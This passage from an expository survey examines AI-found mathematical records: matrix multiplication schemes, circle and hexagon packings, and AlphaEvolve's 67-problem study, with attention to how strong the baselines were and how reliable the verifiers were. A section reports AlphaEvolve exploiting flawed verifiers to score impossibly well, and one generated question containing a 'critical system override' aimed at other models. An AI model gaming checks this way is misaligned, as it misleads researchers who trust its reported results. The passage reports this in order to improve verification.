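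A more serious challenge to the claim is a possible earlier scheme within the same narrow class. Dumas and colleagues note that Igor Kaporin had announced a "similar result" in November 2024, in a paper on complex solutions of the Brent equations. *Complex to Rational Fast Matrix Multiplication* (Moran, Schwartz and Yuan, 2026) also discusses Kaporin's algorithms together with Google DeepMind's. Kaporin used nonlinear least squares, a numerical method, so his priority depends on whether his coefficients are exact. If they are, AlphaEvolve's 48-term scheme is different from his but not the first. Epoch AI nevertheless credits AlphaEvolve with the first such scheme over the complex numbers.

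| Method for 4×4 matrices | Year | Multiplications | Where it works | Recursive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School method | | 64 | All the number systems below | Yes |
| Winograd | 1968 | 48 | Commuting entries | No |
| Strassen, applied twice | 1969 | 49 | All the number systems here | Yes |
| Waksman | 1970 | 46 | Commuting entries, with division by 2 | No |
| AlphaTensor | 2022 | 47 | Modulo 2 | Yes |
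| Kaporin | 2024 | 48, as reported | Complex numbers | Yes |
| AlphaEvolve | 2025 | 48 | Complex numbers | Yes |
| Dumas and colleagues | 2025 | 48 | Wherever division by 2 is possible | Yes |

The verifier confirms that AlphaEvolve's 48 terms multiply matrices correctly, but it can't check whether they are the first improvement in 56 years, because that depends on which methods in this table count as competitors. For multiplying two 4×4 matrices of ordinary numbers with as few multiplications as possible, a method with 46 is still better. Among recursive methods for ordinary numbers, none used fewer than 49 until Kaporin's or AlphaEvolve's.

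### Removing the complex numbers

Davis doubted that the scheme had much practical value. Multiplying two complex numbers takes three real multiplications, so he estimated that the scheme would need between 50 and 144 real multiplications for real matrices.

Dumas and colleagues answered this objection the same month with a version that uses only rational coefficients. Their method turns one scheme into another. Instead of multiplying *A* by *B*, one can choose invertible matrices *U*, *V* and *W* and multiply *U*⁻¹*AV* by *V*⁻¹*BW*. The result is *U*⁻¹(*AB*)*W*, from which it is easy to recover *AB*. Rewriting the calculation in terms of the original entries gives a new scheme with the same number of terms but different coefficients. Some choices put *i* into Strassen's scheme, which doesn't need it, and Dumas and colleagues found one that removes *i* from AlphaEvolve's. According to Moran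 and colleagues, no such change can remove the complex numbers from Kaporin's scheme, so it can't be turned into AlphaEvolve's this way.

To find the right matrices, Dumas and colleagues studied the scheme's symmetries. They found that a group of 32 symmetries generates all 48 terms from just two of them. With FunSearch, people had learned about the cap set partly by reading the program that built it. AlphaEvolve's program was a general optimizer with a lot of random noise, and mathematicians found the structure only by analysing its output.

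Even without complex numbers, fewer multiplications don't necessarily make a program faster. *About That 4x4 Matrix Multiplication Result* counts 1,264 additions in AlphaEvolve's scheme before any optimization, compared with 318 in Strassen's, which can be reduced to 132. Dumas and colleagues reduced their version to 289 additions and 26 multiplications by constants, and later worked on its numerical accuracy in *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices* (2026). Maple mostly uses the school method, which is usually fastest because it accesses memory efficiently. In theory, exponents much lower than 2.792 are possible. The best in 2024 was 2.3713, but only for impractically large matrices. In October 2026, OpenAI claimed faster asymptotic matrix multiplication.

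The next target is 47 terms. Epoch AI's *The Rank of the 4×4 Matrix-Multiplication Tensor* lists it as an open problem and specifies what counts as a solution. Each product must have a combination of entries of *A* on the left and a combination of entries of *B* on the right, which rules out Waksman's method. The scheme must also work over the complex numbers, which rules out AlphaTensor's. The verifier doesn't allow decimals, so one half has to be written as "1/2" rather than "0.5". Epoch AI thinks a solution probably exists, but warns that someone might find it just by using more computing power, without new mathematical insight.

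## Packing and other record tables: how strong were the human baselines?

AlphaEvolve also beat records for problems far less famous than matrix multiplication, such as packing circles into a square. For some of these problems, few people had ever tried to improve the old record, and checking the new answer doesn't reveal that.

### Twenty-six circles in a square

The task is to place 26 circles of any size in a unit square, without overlaps, so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. A simple arrangement, with 25 circles of radius 0.1 in a 5-by-5 grid and a 26th of radius 0.041 in the gap between four of them, gives a total of 2.541. The human record was 2.634, listed on Erich Friedman's website of packing problems. AlphaEvolve reached 2.63586 in 2025, an improvement of less than 0.1%.

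Nobody knows the optimum. Berthold, Kamp and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-the-Box Global Optimization for Packing Problems*, derive an upper bound from the areas. The circles' total area can't exceed that of the unit square, so the squares of their radii add up to at most 1/π. For a fixed sum of squares, the sum of the radii is largest when they are all equal, so the radii of *n* circles add up to at most √(*n*/π). For 26 circles this bound is 2.877, well above the sum for any known packing.

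The old record has a patchy history, which Eckard Specht's website Packomania sets out in *The best known packings of variable-sized circles in a square*. Around 2011, David W. Cantrell posted packings for every number of circles up to 100 on the newsgroup sci.math. He had earlier used a newsgroup to present record packings of equal circles, which he made by "tightening" known ones (Cantrell 2009, *Packing unit circles in squares*). Specht's own program soon improved many of the 2011 packings, but the page with his results disappeared in 2012 and came back only in July 2026. The table available in the meantime, Friedman's, stops at 40 circles and gives three decimals and no coordinates. As far as this history shows, AlphaEvolve's competition consisted of Cantrell's newsgroup posts and the results of Specht's program, which had been offline for 13 years.

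AlphaEvolve's record lasted about two months. In July 2025 Yiping Wang announced a packing with a sum of 2.635977. *ShinkaEvolve* (Lange, Imajuku and Cetin, 2025) then described an open-source system from Sakana AI that beat AlphaEvolve after testing fewer than 150 programs, with a packing that scores 2.63598283. *ThetaEvolve* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2025) reported 2.63598308 using a single open model with 8 billion parameters, where AlphaEvolve had used two large Gemini models. These teams had the advantage of knowing that a packing better than 2.634 existed. Even so, small systems beat 2.634 so easily that it was probably not close to the limit of what people could have done.

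The winning programs also relied heavily on existing methods. ShinkaEvolve's program starts with the circles in a spiral, then alternates between random changes and SLSQP, a standard routine that adjusts all positions and radii together within the constraints. According to Berthold and colleagues, OpenEvolve, an open-source relative of AlphaEvolve, ended up using SLSQP too.

"Best known" can also mean only best known to the person who keeps the table. On 27 July 2026, Specht announced that he had beaten Wang's 2.635977 with 2.635983084918. He soon learned that Haowei Lin had published this record two weeks earlier, and changed the credit. The ThetaEvolve paper had already printed the same value, to eight decimals, in 2025. The ThetaEvolve and Packomania packings both lack symmetry, so they are probably the same.

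### Tolerances and rounding

AlphaEvolve's multiplication scheme used only integers and half-integers, so its check could be exact. The coordinates of a good packing are usually irrational, so a program has to round them, and circles that should touch may then overlap slightly. Some verifiers allow a tolerance for this. AlphaEvolve's circle-packing check has none, whereas OpenEvolve's accepts overlaps of up to 0.000001.

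Even a tiny tolerance can let a verifier accept a result better than the proven optimum. A single circle in the unit square can't have a radius above 0.5, but a verifier with OpenEvolve's tolerance would accept 0.500001. A search program that maximizes the score will find such gains even if no one intends it to. Berthold and colleagues report that optimization solvers also tend to exploit tolerances.

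If a packing is valid only to within a tolerance *e*, subtracting *e* from every radius without moving the centres makes it strictly valid. A circle that stuck out of the square by at most *e* now fits inside, and two circles that overlapped by at most *e* no longer do, because the sum of their radii has fallen by 2*e*. The score of a 26-circle packing drops by 26*e*, which is 0.000026 for a tolerance of 0.000001 and 0.0000026 for a tolerance of 0.0000001.

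ThetaEvolve used OpenEvolve's tolerance, so its packing is certain to score at least 2.635957 after shrinking. ThetaEvolve notes that this still beats AlphaEvolve's 2.635863. The same reasoning doesn't establish that ThetaEvolve beat ShinkaEvolve, because their scores differ by only 0.00000025, about a hundredth of what the tolerance could add. Packomania's value suggests that ThetaEvolve's score was nonetheless genuine, since a score inflated by the tolerance would normally be higher than 2.63598308.

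No packing needs a tolerance in its final check. If the published centres and radii are finite decimals, a program can compute the squared distance between two centres exactly and compare it with the square of the summed radii. Berthold and colleagues come close to this standard. They keep the centres fixed, adjust the radii in high-precision arithmetic with a safety margin of 10⁻¹⁵, and then require every condition to hold with zero tolerance in standard 16-digit computer arithmetic. They acknowledge that this last check isn't a proof in exact arithmetic.

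The checking code may also contain mistakes. The ThetaEvolve team found typos in the code that Google DeepMind published for a different problem, the third autocorrelation inequality. Because of the typos, the code measured a slightly different quantity, so the team corrected it and warned that its own results could not be compared with AlphaEvolve's.

Rounding can make a valid packing look like a new record. In *The Optimizer Is the Agent*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) claim that their system, ReASearch, improved on the best human packings of 26, 30, 31 and 32 circles, each time by 0.001. For 30 circles, they list 2.843 for ReASearch and 2.842 for people. However, Packomania credits Cantrell with 2.842668, which is 2.842 when truncated to three decimals and 2.843 when rounded. Packomania's current values for 26, 31 and 32 circles would produce the other three gains in the same way, so the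 printed figures don't show that ReASearch beat anyone. The 2.635 listed as the human record for 26 circles is also mislabeled, because people had not reached that value before AlphaEvolve.

### What a standard solver finds

If language models mostly write programs that call standard optimization routines, it makes sense to compare them with good optimization software applied directly to the same problem. Berthold and colleagues did this with two general-purpose solvers, the commercial FICO Xpress and the open-source SCIP.

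The user of such a solver writes down the problem, not a method for solving it. Each circle *i* has a centre (*x*ᵢ, *y*ᵢ) and a radius *r*ᵢ, and the solver has to maximize the sum of the radii under these conditions:

- *r*ᵢ ≤ *x*ᵢ ≤ 1 − *r*ᵢ and *r*ᵢ ≤ *y*ᵢ ≤ 1 − *r*ᵢ, which keeps each circle inside the square
- (*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ)² + (*y*ᵢ − *y*ⱼ)² ≥ (*r*ᵢ + *r*ⱼ)² for every pair, which prevents overlaps

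Packing 26 circles involves 78 unknowns and 325 pairs of circles. A global solver divides the possible values into regions and computes an upper bound for each by solving an easier version of the problem. It discards a region if the bound is no better than the best packing found so far, and otherwise divides it further. If it could finish, it would prove that the best packing found is optimal.

For packings this large, the bounds are too loose to prove optimality. The solvers start with an upper bound of *n*/2, or 13 for 26 circles, because the conditions above limit each radius to 1/2. Berthold and colleagues added the area argument as an extra condition, which tightened the bound and helped the solvers find good packings. They usually ran a solver on a single processor thread, trying random starting points for 5,000 seconds and then searching globally for up to 10,000 seconds. The solvers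 were useful mainly for finding packings, and they did not prove the new ones optimal.

For 32 circles in a square, this approach reached 2.93957, compared with AlphaEvolve's 2.93794. In August 2026, Packomania still listed a packing with the higher value as the record and credited it to Sebastian Pokutta, one of Berthold's co-authors. The team reports no improvement for 26 circles in a square, but says the solvers matched the best published circle packings in almost all cases. After changing only a few symbols in the formulation, the team also set records for 26 and 27 circles in a rectangle with the same perimeter as the square.

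The global search took 3.1 seconds on average to come within 1% of the best-known circle packings in a square. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the figure leaves out the time spent on random starts and the 1% margin is more than ten times AlphaEvolve's lead over people.

The solvers beat many human records too. Berthold and colleagues list 22 improved packings of regular polygons inside other polygons, of which only two replaced results by AlphaEvolve. They improved two records for packing equal circles into an ellipse, a problem on which Friedman's site had listed nothing new since 2007. They also reduced the side of the smallest known cube that holds 11 unit cubes from 2.9121, a record Friedman set in 1998, to 2.8945.

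These results required human expertise, though less than a new algorithm would. For the polygons, the researchers explicitly required the centres to be a certain distance apart, which the other conditions already implied. In tests with shorter time limits, the solvers found valid packings in 734 of 750 cases with this added condition and in 416 without it. Two of the researchers work for the company that sells Xpress and the other three belong to the institute that develops SCIP, so they have a stake in the outcome. Anyone can check the packings, but the claim that such solvers are now ready for general use calls for more caution.

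Packomania provides another test, because its table gained many new records within weeks of its return. On 1 August 2026, Everett Dutton of Gurobi, another solver company, had improvements for 26 different numbers of circles. Ten days later, Jason Liang had 21 new records. By 16 August, Cantrell's packings still held the record for 27 of the 30 cases from 2 to 31 circles, with the 26-circle case among the three exceptions, but for only 5 of the 51 cases from 50 to 100. Cantrell's table was therefore a strong baseline for most small numbers of circles but a weak one for large numbers.

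### Hexagons and ImprovEvolve's answer

Another of AlphaEvolve's packing problems is to find the smallest regular hexagon that holds a given number of regular hexagons with sides of length 1. For 12 hexagons, the human record was a side length of 4. The record for 13 was also 4, so the best known packing of 12 was no better than the 13-hexagon packing with one hexagon removed. AlphaEvolve reduced the side length for 12 hexagons to 3.9419.

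Berthold's team had earlier published solver results of 3.9249 for 11 hexagons and 3.9417 for 12, both better than AlphaEvolve's. Kravatskiy and colleagues responded with ImprovEvolve, in which a language model evolves three functions. One creates a starting arrangement, one improves an arrangement, and one disturbs it at random. A fixed procedure alternates between disturbing and improving, and keeps a new arrangement only if it is at least as good. This is a version of basin-hopping, a method from 1997, so people supplied the overall search strategy and the language model wrote the three functions it uses.

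ImprovEvolve beat the solvers' earlier results, and the solvers then caught up on almost every size. The table gives the side length of the outer hexagon, so smaller is better.

| Hexagons | Record before AI | AlphaEvolve | ImprovEvolve | Solvers, newer results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 3.9434 | 3.9301 | 3.9245 | 3.92451 |
| 12 | 4.0000 | 3.9419 | 3.9416 | 3.94165 |
| 14 | 4.2724 | | 4.2690 (edited) | 4.26900 |
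| 15 | 4.4541 | | 4.4473 | 4.44728 |
| 16 | 4.5363 | | 4.5275 | 4.52788 |
| 17 | 4.6188 | | 4.6136 (edited) | 4.61362 |
| 23 | 5.4286 | | 5.4000 (edited) | 5.40001 |

"Edited" means that a person replaced the optimization routine in ImprovEvolve's evolved program with SLSQP and loosened some of its settings. Without these edits, ImprovEvolve matched the human record for 14 and 17 hexagons but fell short for 23.

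The two approaches differ clearly only for 16 hexagons, where ImprovEvolve is ahead. Because two such different methods arrive at nearly the same lengths, those lengths are much better baselines than the ones AlphaEvolve had to beat. They may even be optimal, although nobody has proved it.

The 11-hexagon case also shows that a new record can be largely a refinement of a known arrangement. ImprovEvolve's best packing has a structure similar to AlphaEvolve's, but with the pieces in better positions. ImprovEvolve also found a quite different arrangement with a length of 3.9269, which beats AlphaEvolve's packing too.

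### Other records that AlphaEvolve broke

Solvers are less suited to some of AlphaEvolve's other problems, such as the kissing number, which is the largest number of equal spheres that can touch another sphere of the same size without overlapping. It is 6 for circles in the plane and 12 for spheres in ordinary space. In 11 dimensions, Novikov and colleagues reported that AlphaEvolve had raised the largest known arrangement from 592 spheres to 593. A solver would need 6,523 coordinates and 175,528 conditions on pairs of spheres to describe that arrangement, and Berthold and colleagues name the kissing number as a problem where the growth in coordinates and conditions causes trouble. A weak solver result would therefore be little evidence of how strong the old record was.

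Four other problems concern constants that mathematicians can only confine between two bounds. AlphaEvolve improved the bound that depends on a construction.

The autocorrelation inequalities concern the autoconvolution of a function *f* that is never negative, which is the total of the products at each position as a mirrored copy of *f* slides past the original. If *f* is a flat block, its autoconvolution is a triangle. The first inequality is about how low the peak of the autoconvolution can be, compared with the square of the area under *f*, if *f* is zero outside an interval of length 1/2. The block gives 2, and the best function known in April 2026 gives 1.5029. The second is about how flat the autoconvolution can be, on a scale where 1 is perfectly flat. The block scores 2/3, while AlphaEvolve found a jagged function with 50,000 steps that scores 0.96102.

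Erdős's minimum overlap problem is to split the numbers from 1 to 2*n* into two sets of equal size so that the most frequent difference between a number in the first set and a number in the second occurs as few times as possible. With the numbers 1 to 4, the split into {1, 2} and {3, 4} produces −2 twice, but {1, 4} and {2, 3} produces no difference more than once. The question is how small this highest count can be as a fraction of *n* when *n* is very large.

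The last problem compares sums with differences. The set {0, 1, 3} has six distinct sums of two elements but seven distinct differences, because 1 + 3 and 3 + 1 are equal while 1 − 3 and 3 − 1 are not. Mathematicians want to know how much larger the set of differences can be than the set of sums, expressed as an exponent.

Davis, Ivanisvili and Tao (2026) maintain *Optimization Constants in Mathematics*, a public list of the best bounds on such constants. Its most recent progress entry dates from April 2026. The table combines the list's values with those published for the individual systems. In the last two rows, the older records and AlphaEvolve's values come from Novikov and colleagues.

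| Constant | Better is | Human record | AlphaEvolve | Best value since | Proven limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First autocorrelation | Lower | 1.5098 | 1.50316 | 1.5029 | 1.2802 |
| Second autocorrelation | Higher | 0.94136 | 0.96102 | 0.96258 | 1 |
| Minimum overlap | Lower | 0.380927 | 0.380924 | 0.380876 | 0.379005 |
| Sums and differences | Higher | 1.14465 | 1.1584 | 1.173077 | 1.33333 |

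Later work has improved on AlphaEvolve's results in all four rows. ThetaEvolve lowered the first autocorrelation bound to 1.503133, and others later reached 1.5029. ImprovEvolve's evolved program for the second autocorrelation inequality scored only 0.9512, but it passed AlphaEvolve after a person modified it to start from AlphaEvolve's function. The gain since AlphaEvolve is more than ten times as large as AlphaEvolve's own for minimum overlap, and slightly larger for sums and differences.

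Kravatskiy and colleagues attribute the human record in the table for the second autocorrelation inequality to Jaech and Joseph, who published it in 2025. An older bound was 0.88922, so people had already made most of the improvement from that bound to AlphaEvolve's value.

Even a carefully kept table can omit a record. For the cap set constant, *Optimization Constants in Mathematics* gives FunSearch's bound but leaves out Naslund's higher one, known since at least 2024. The maintainers warn that they don't certify the entries and advise readers to check the original sources. An AI team that takes its baseline from a single table could announce a result as a record when someone else had already beaten it.

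### Grading a baseline

These cases suggest five things to report alongside a new record: how long the problem had been open, how many independent teams had worked on it, how much computing they had used, whether anyone had tried a standard solver, and how large the gain was.

A record's age is the easiest measure of its strength to report, but also the easiest to misread, because an old record may never have faced a serious attempt to break it. An off-the-shelf solver beat the record for packing 11 cubes, which had stood since 1998. The record for the 24-mark Golomb ruler had stood even longer when an exhaustive search proved it optimal.

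The number of teams and the amount of computing used come closer to measuring that effort, but often nobody recorded them. Berthold and colleagues don't know how people found the old packings of circles in an ellipse or checked that the circles were inside it. The number of teams can also change quickly. At least six groups now contribute records to Friedman's site, so a result that beats his tables today means more than one that beat them in early 2025.

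A missing solver run is the one weakness an AI team can fix itself. Trying the setup that Berthold and colleagues used would have taken only a few hours on one processor thread. If the solver beats the published record, its result should become the baseline before the AI system starts. If it fails, the old record looks stronger, provided someone competent wrote the formulation. Problems such as the kissing number in 11 dimensions are too large for this setup, so a specialized search program would be a fairer comparison.

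Percentage gains can mislead because they depend on the scale of the problem. Comparing the gain with the distance between the old record and the proven limit is often more informative. By this measure, AlphaEvolve closed about 34% of the remaining gap for the second autocorrelation inequality, 3% for the first and 0.2% for minimum overlap. A large gain can still mean that the old record was poor, so this measure can't replace the other four criteria. It also helps to know whether the new object has a new structure or is a more precise version of the old one.

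On these criteria, Strassen's 49 multiplications were a strong baseline because they had stood for decades and AlphaTensor had already searched for a shorter scheme. The 26-circle record was much weaker, since two people account for nearly all its known history and the gain was tiny. The 12-hexagon record was weaker still, because it was the packing for 13 with one hexagon removed. A count of records broken would weight all three equally.

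### Results on neglected problems

A result that beats a weak baseline can still be correct and useful. Manufacturers solve packing problems when they cut parts from sheets of metal or glass, and a small saving can matter to them even if it is weak evidence of the ability of the system that found it.

In the Zarankiewicz problem of filling grids with ones, Bhan and colleagues studied 44 grid sizes for which the maximum was unknown. To their knowledge, nobody had published explicit lower bounds for these sizes, so any valid grid would have counted as an improvement. But three of the new grids reached a proven upper bound, which makes them optimal however weak the earlier baseline was.

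The case is weaker for the other 41 sizes. Bhan and colleagues also ran their system on seven grid sizes with known answers, and it found an optimal grid for only four of them. Many of the 41 new bounds may therefore leave room for improvement, although some could be optimal if the upper bounds are too high. Testing a system on solved cases can partly substitute for a human baseline, because it shows how often the system fails to reach the optimum. The new bounds are already useful, because dense grids of this kind also give lower bounds on bipartite Ramsey numbers, another much-studied quantity in combinatorics.

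Attention from AI researchers can also improve a neglected field beyond what their own systems find. Berthold and colleagues started with the circle-packing problems from the AlphaEvolve paper and then packed cubes, tetrahedra and other solids, in many cases producing the first published solutions. Specht mentioned the new results from language models when he revived his table. The table now gives coordinates and twelve decimals for every number of circles up to 100, so the next system to claim a record will be compared with a much better baseline than AlphaEvolve was.

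## AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, the largest study of AlphaEvolve, describes tests of the system on 67 problems in analysis, combinatorics, geometry and number theory. Unlike the FunSearch paper, it also covers problems on which the system failed. Bogdan Georgiev and Adam Zsolt Wagner of Google DeepMind wrote the paper with university mathematicians Javier Gómez-Serrano and Terence Tao. They posted it in November 2025 and revised it that December.

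### The problems and the tally

The team took its problems from the mathematical literature. Colleagues suggested some, and a literature search program based on Gemini suggested another. Most ask for bounds on some quantity, and AlphaEvolve usually worked on the bound that a construction could improve. The authors say they wanted to share the results on every problem they tried, even briefly. However, they mostly chose problems that suit AlphaEvolve, so its success rate here doesn't carry over to mathematics in general.

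The paper reports that AlphaEvolve rediscovered the best known solutions in most cases and improved on them in several, but it gives no exact tally. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), AlphaEvolve improved on the best known result for 23 problems (34%) and matched it for 36 (54%), which leaves 8 (12%) where it did neither. For the more than 50 problems in the original announcement of AlphaEvolve, Novikov and colleagues had reported improvements in about 20% of cases and matches in about 75%.

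Matches differ in significance because the list includes solved problems. On those, a match is the best possible result, but the language model may remember the answer. For example, the best function in the Hausdorff–Young inequality is known to be a Gaussian, or bell curve, and AlphaEvolve proposed one within two rounds. The tally also doesn't show when results within a problem were mixed. The Heilbronn problem is to place points in a given shape so that no three of them form a small triangle. AlphaEvolve set a record for 11 points in an equilateral triangle but none for points in a square.

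The work is impressive mainly for how many problems four people could cover. Gómez-Serrano told Quanta Magazine that an expert might have obtained any one of the results in a few months. The team, who were not experts in many of these fields, needed a day or two for each. Setting up a problem took at most a few hours on average.

### Searching for one object or for a formula

To look for the best construction of a fixed size, the team used what it calls search mode. As with matrix multiplication, AlphaEvolve evolves a program that searches for constructions. Each program has a time limit, such as 100 seconds, and is scored on the best construction it finds. One slow call to a language model can therefore start a search through millions of candidates. Each new program starts from the best construction so far and tries to improve it. Early programs tend to make large changes and later ones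 small adjustments, so the final construction may come from a chain of programs that is hard to interpret.

In generalizer mode, AlphaEvolve must write one program that works for every size *n*, and the score is an average over many sizes. The team hoped the language model would find a pattern in the solutions for small *n* and turn it into a general rule. This worked better when they showed AlphaEvolve only the best solutions for small *n*.

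The team tested AlphaEvolve on the classic puzzle of how far a stack of *n* blocks of length 1 can lean over the edge of a table. The answer is half of 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n*, so four blocks can reach 25/24, more than a full block length. The team disguised the puzzle as a request for a list of numbers that scores well under a given piece of code. AlphaEvolve produced the right formula after one or two rounds, although the language model may have recognized the puzzle anyway.

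A tiling problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad was a harder test. According to Tao's blog post *math discovery at scale* (2025), AlphaEvolve found the optimal arrangement of tiles in this way, which no frontier model could do at the time. It could not prove that the arrangement was optimal.

A pattern that holds for every size tested may still fail for larger ones. In the sum-product problem, the task is to choose *N* numbers modulo a prime *p*, with *N* about √*p*, so that they have few distinct sums and few distinct products. Known constructions keep both counts to about *N*^(3/2). For primes around a billion, AlphaEvolve found sets that did slightly better. The mathematicians examined the construction and concluded that its advantage would disappear for large *N*, which a score averaged over a range of primes could not have revealed. The advantage depended on log log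 *N* being small, and log log *N* grows so slowly that it is only about 2.3 at the sizes tested.

The team compared language models on the first autocorrelation inequality. The cheaper model cost about a fifteenth as much per input token and a thirtieth as much per output token, but needed only about twice as many calls. Running the cheaper model many times was the least expensive way to beat the published bound, costing a few dollars in total for the language model. Running 20 searches in parallel instead of 2 beat the bound sooner but took more calls overall.

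Stronger models helped more on harder problems. For example, the cheap model never found the most elaborate Nikodym sets. But runs that used only expensive models sometimes did worse than runs that also used cheap ones. Georgiev and colleagues suggest that the cheap models' ideas, though worse on average, add variety.

### Answers that fool the verifier

Verifier exploits are answers that score well under the checking code without solving the intended problem. Tao writes that AlphaEvolve was "extremely good" at finding them.

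Paul Erdős asked whether every convex polygon has a vertex with no four other vertices at the same distance from it. A counterexample would be a convex polygon in which every vertex has four others equally far from it. The team's first verifier treated distances as equal if they agreed to high numerical precision, and AlphaEvolve quickly met this test by placing many vertices in almost the same spot.

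If a polygon's 12 vertices lie in three tiny clusters of four, near the corners of a triangle, each vertex is almost the same distance from all four vertices of another cluster. The polygon therefore passes the check, but it is not a counterexample, because the distances are not exactly equal.

Another exploit used a mistake in the scoring rule rather than rounding. The problem was to find the fewest triangles a large network can contain for a given share of all possible links. Razborov had already determined the exact curve relating the two. The team asked AlphaEvolve for 100 networks, plotted each as a point, joined neighbouring points with straight lines and used the area underneath as the score, with smaller areas being better. However, the true curve bulges upwards in places, so a straight line between two points on it can run below it. AlphaEvolve chose networks whose connecting lines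 cut off as much of the bulges as possible, and its score was better than the true optimum. The team knew this was impossible because the problem was already solved, but on an open problem the score could have looked like a discovery.

The project's first problem went wrong in a similar way. AlphaEvolve could propose any mathematical function, and the verifier estimated an integral numerically. AlphaEvolve always ended up with a highly irregular function that made the estimate inaccurate and the score impossibly high.

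Language models can be exploited too. In a bonus experiment with logic puzzles, AlphaEvolve wrote questions for weaker language models that might have been instructed to lie. Readers of Tao's post noticed that one successful question contained a "critical system override" with an order to tell the truth.

### Closing the loopholes

Penalties can stop an exploit from improving the score. For the polygons, the team fixed the largest distance between vertices at 1 and divided the error in the distances by the square of the shortest side, so that squeezing the vertices together no longer helped. Dividing by the side alone would not be enough, because the distances from a vertex to nearby points lined up perpendicular to the line of sight differ only by about the square of the gaps between those points. With the new score, AlphaEvolve found polygons in which every vertex has three others at equal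 distance, as people had before, but none in which every vertex has four.

The team also restricted the candidates in some problems. In one, which asks for cylinders that all touch one another, arrangements with nearly parallel cylinders can pass verification because of numerical errors, so the team required every contact to lie inside a box with sides of length 100. In the autocorrelation problems, the team allowed only step functions with steps of equal width. The autoconvolution of such a function consists of straight segments, so its peak lies at one of finitely many known positions, and a verifier can check those positions instead of estimating the peak.

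Exact arithmetic removes rounding errors, but it can be slow or exclude good answers. For one problem, the team compared a fast verifier that used rounded decimals with a slower, more reliable one that used fractions. In another, AlphaEvolve had to arrange points and lines so that as many points as possible lay on lines. Rounding errors make it impossible to check whether a point is exactly on a line, so the team allowed only points with whole-number coordinates and lines with rational slopes and intercepts. This made the check exact, but some arrangements cannot be drawn under these restrictions.

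Tao also recommends interval arithmetic, which replaces each rounded number with lower and upper bounds guaranteed to contain the true value. A verifier can then score conservatively, using the bound less favourable to the candidate and giving credit only for what is certain.

One example is the moving sofa problem, which is to find the largest flat shape that can get around a right-angled corner in a corridor. AlphaEvolve specified the sofa's position at only a finite number of moments, so part of the sofa could have passed through a wall between them. The verifier counted only the parts that provably stayed inside the corridor the whole time. AlphaEvolve then rediscovered the best sofa for the original problem and found new designs for variants, including one in three dimensions.

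The team fixed the triangle score in a similar way. Removing links from a network cannot create triangles, and adding links raises the share of triangles by at most three times the increase in the share of links. Each network therefore sets an upper limit on the true curve. The limit is flat to the left of the network's point and rises with slope 3 to the right. The area below all these limits is never smaller than the area under the true curve. With this score, AlphaEvolve approached the correct answer.

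A theorem can sometimes turn an approximate answer into an exact one. For kissing numbers, the team applied such a theorem once the total error was below about 10⁻²⁰. It did not do this for spherical designs, which are sets of points on a sphere over which certain polynomials have the same average as over the whole sphere. The team accepted point sets with an error below 10⁻⁸ and reported that some improved on the literature, but acknowledged that they were only high-precision candidates. It left proving that exact solutions exist nearby to future work.

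People still need to inspect surprising results, because not all of them are exploits. In a problem about polynomials whose roots add up to zero, the team thought it knew exactly which pairs of coefficients made a certain inequality true. It asked AlphaEvolve for polynomials that ruled out all other pairs, but AlphaEvolve could not rule out some of them. When the mathematicians looked at the polynomials, they realized they had overlooked that an odd number of nonzero real roots of equal absolute value cannot add up to zero. This led them to two new conjectures, which Tang proved after the paper's release.

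### How much expert hints helped

Georgiev and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve always did much better when the user was an expert on the problem, and that an insightful hint almost always improved the results significantly. They give no overall measurement of this effect, but several experiments show it.

In a difference basis, roughly the opposite of a Golomb ruler, every distance from 1 to *n* must occur at least once, with as few marks as possible. The score is the square of the number of marks divided by *n*, and lower is better. The previous record used 128 marks to cover every distance up to 6,166, which gives 2.6571. AlphaEvolve couldn't beat this by itself. It reached 2.6390 after the team gave it code for Singer difference sets, an algebraic construction, so people supplied the main mathematical idea behind the new record.

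Hints do not always get AlphaEvolve to the best possible result. In the Erdős discrepancy problem, the aim is to write a long sequence of +1s and −1s in which, for every step size *d*, the running total of the terms at positions *d*, 2*d*, 3*d* and so on stays between −2 and 2. AlphaEvolve reached 200 terms before its progress slowed. When advised to try sequences in which the term at position *nm* is roughly the product of the terms at *n* and *m*, it reached 380 terms in the same time, compared with a possible maximum of 1,160.

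A poor hint can worsen AlphaEvolve's results, because the system tends to keep the gist of the advice it gets. In the team's first experiment, people imposed their own search method and the system did badly. Gómez-Serrano also told Quanta Magazine that encouragement such as "You can do this" seemed to improve results, though nobody on the team knows why.

### Where AlphaEvolve fell short

Like FunSearch, AlphaEvolve works best when the score rewards partial progress, so the team chose scores that do. For the touching cylinders, they measured how far each pair was from touching instead of counting the pairs that touched. AlphaEvolve then found a near-perfect arrangement of seven cylinders in two hours. It never got close with eight, but it may be impossible for all eight to touch each other.

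The same uncertainty applies to the famous conjectures on the list. AlphaEvolve usually found the examples that mathematicians already believed to be the best possible, and it disproved no major conjecture. Tao says the obvious explanation is that the conjectures are true, but he also suggests that AlphaEvolve may have tried only the constructions that earlier researchers had tried privately and never reported. He sees some value in recording such failures systematically, since mathematicians could then routinely search for obvious counterexamples to a new conjecture. Google DeepMind (2026) quotes him as saying that mathematicians can now quickly test possible inequalities this way before trying to prove them.

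Other failures are clearer because a better answer is known. One problem asks how many more differences than sums a set of whole numbers can have, measured by an exponent. A construction based on a high-dimensional simplex, the analogue of a triangle, gives 1.2715, but AlphaEvolve reached only about 1.21 within a few hours. It also fell short on an elementary estimate of how common prime numbers are, reaching a lower bound of 0.938. A 19th-century method gives 0.9926, and the true value is 1. The team had deliberately hidden what the problem was, so this test alone proves little. But Tao reports that AlphaEvolve struggled with this kind of number theory even when it had suitable hints.

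Some failures may be due to the search space. In one problem about functions and their Fourier transforms, AlphaEvolve's best upper bound was 0.3216, whereas other researchers had announced 0.3102. Their work suggests that the ideal function is not smooth enough to belong to the family the team let AlphaEvolve search, in which case more computing time would not help.

Georgiev and colleagues conclude that AlphaEvolve is good at finding constructions that combine standard ideas but that nobody has had time to work out. They say it is probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new insight, and they suggest labelling some problems "AlphaEvolve-hard". That label would need care, because a single hint could change the result substantially.

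### From a pattern to a proof: Kakeya sets

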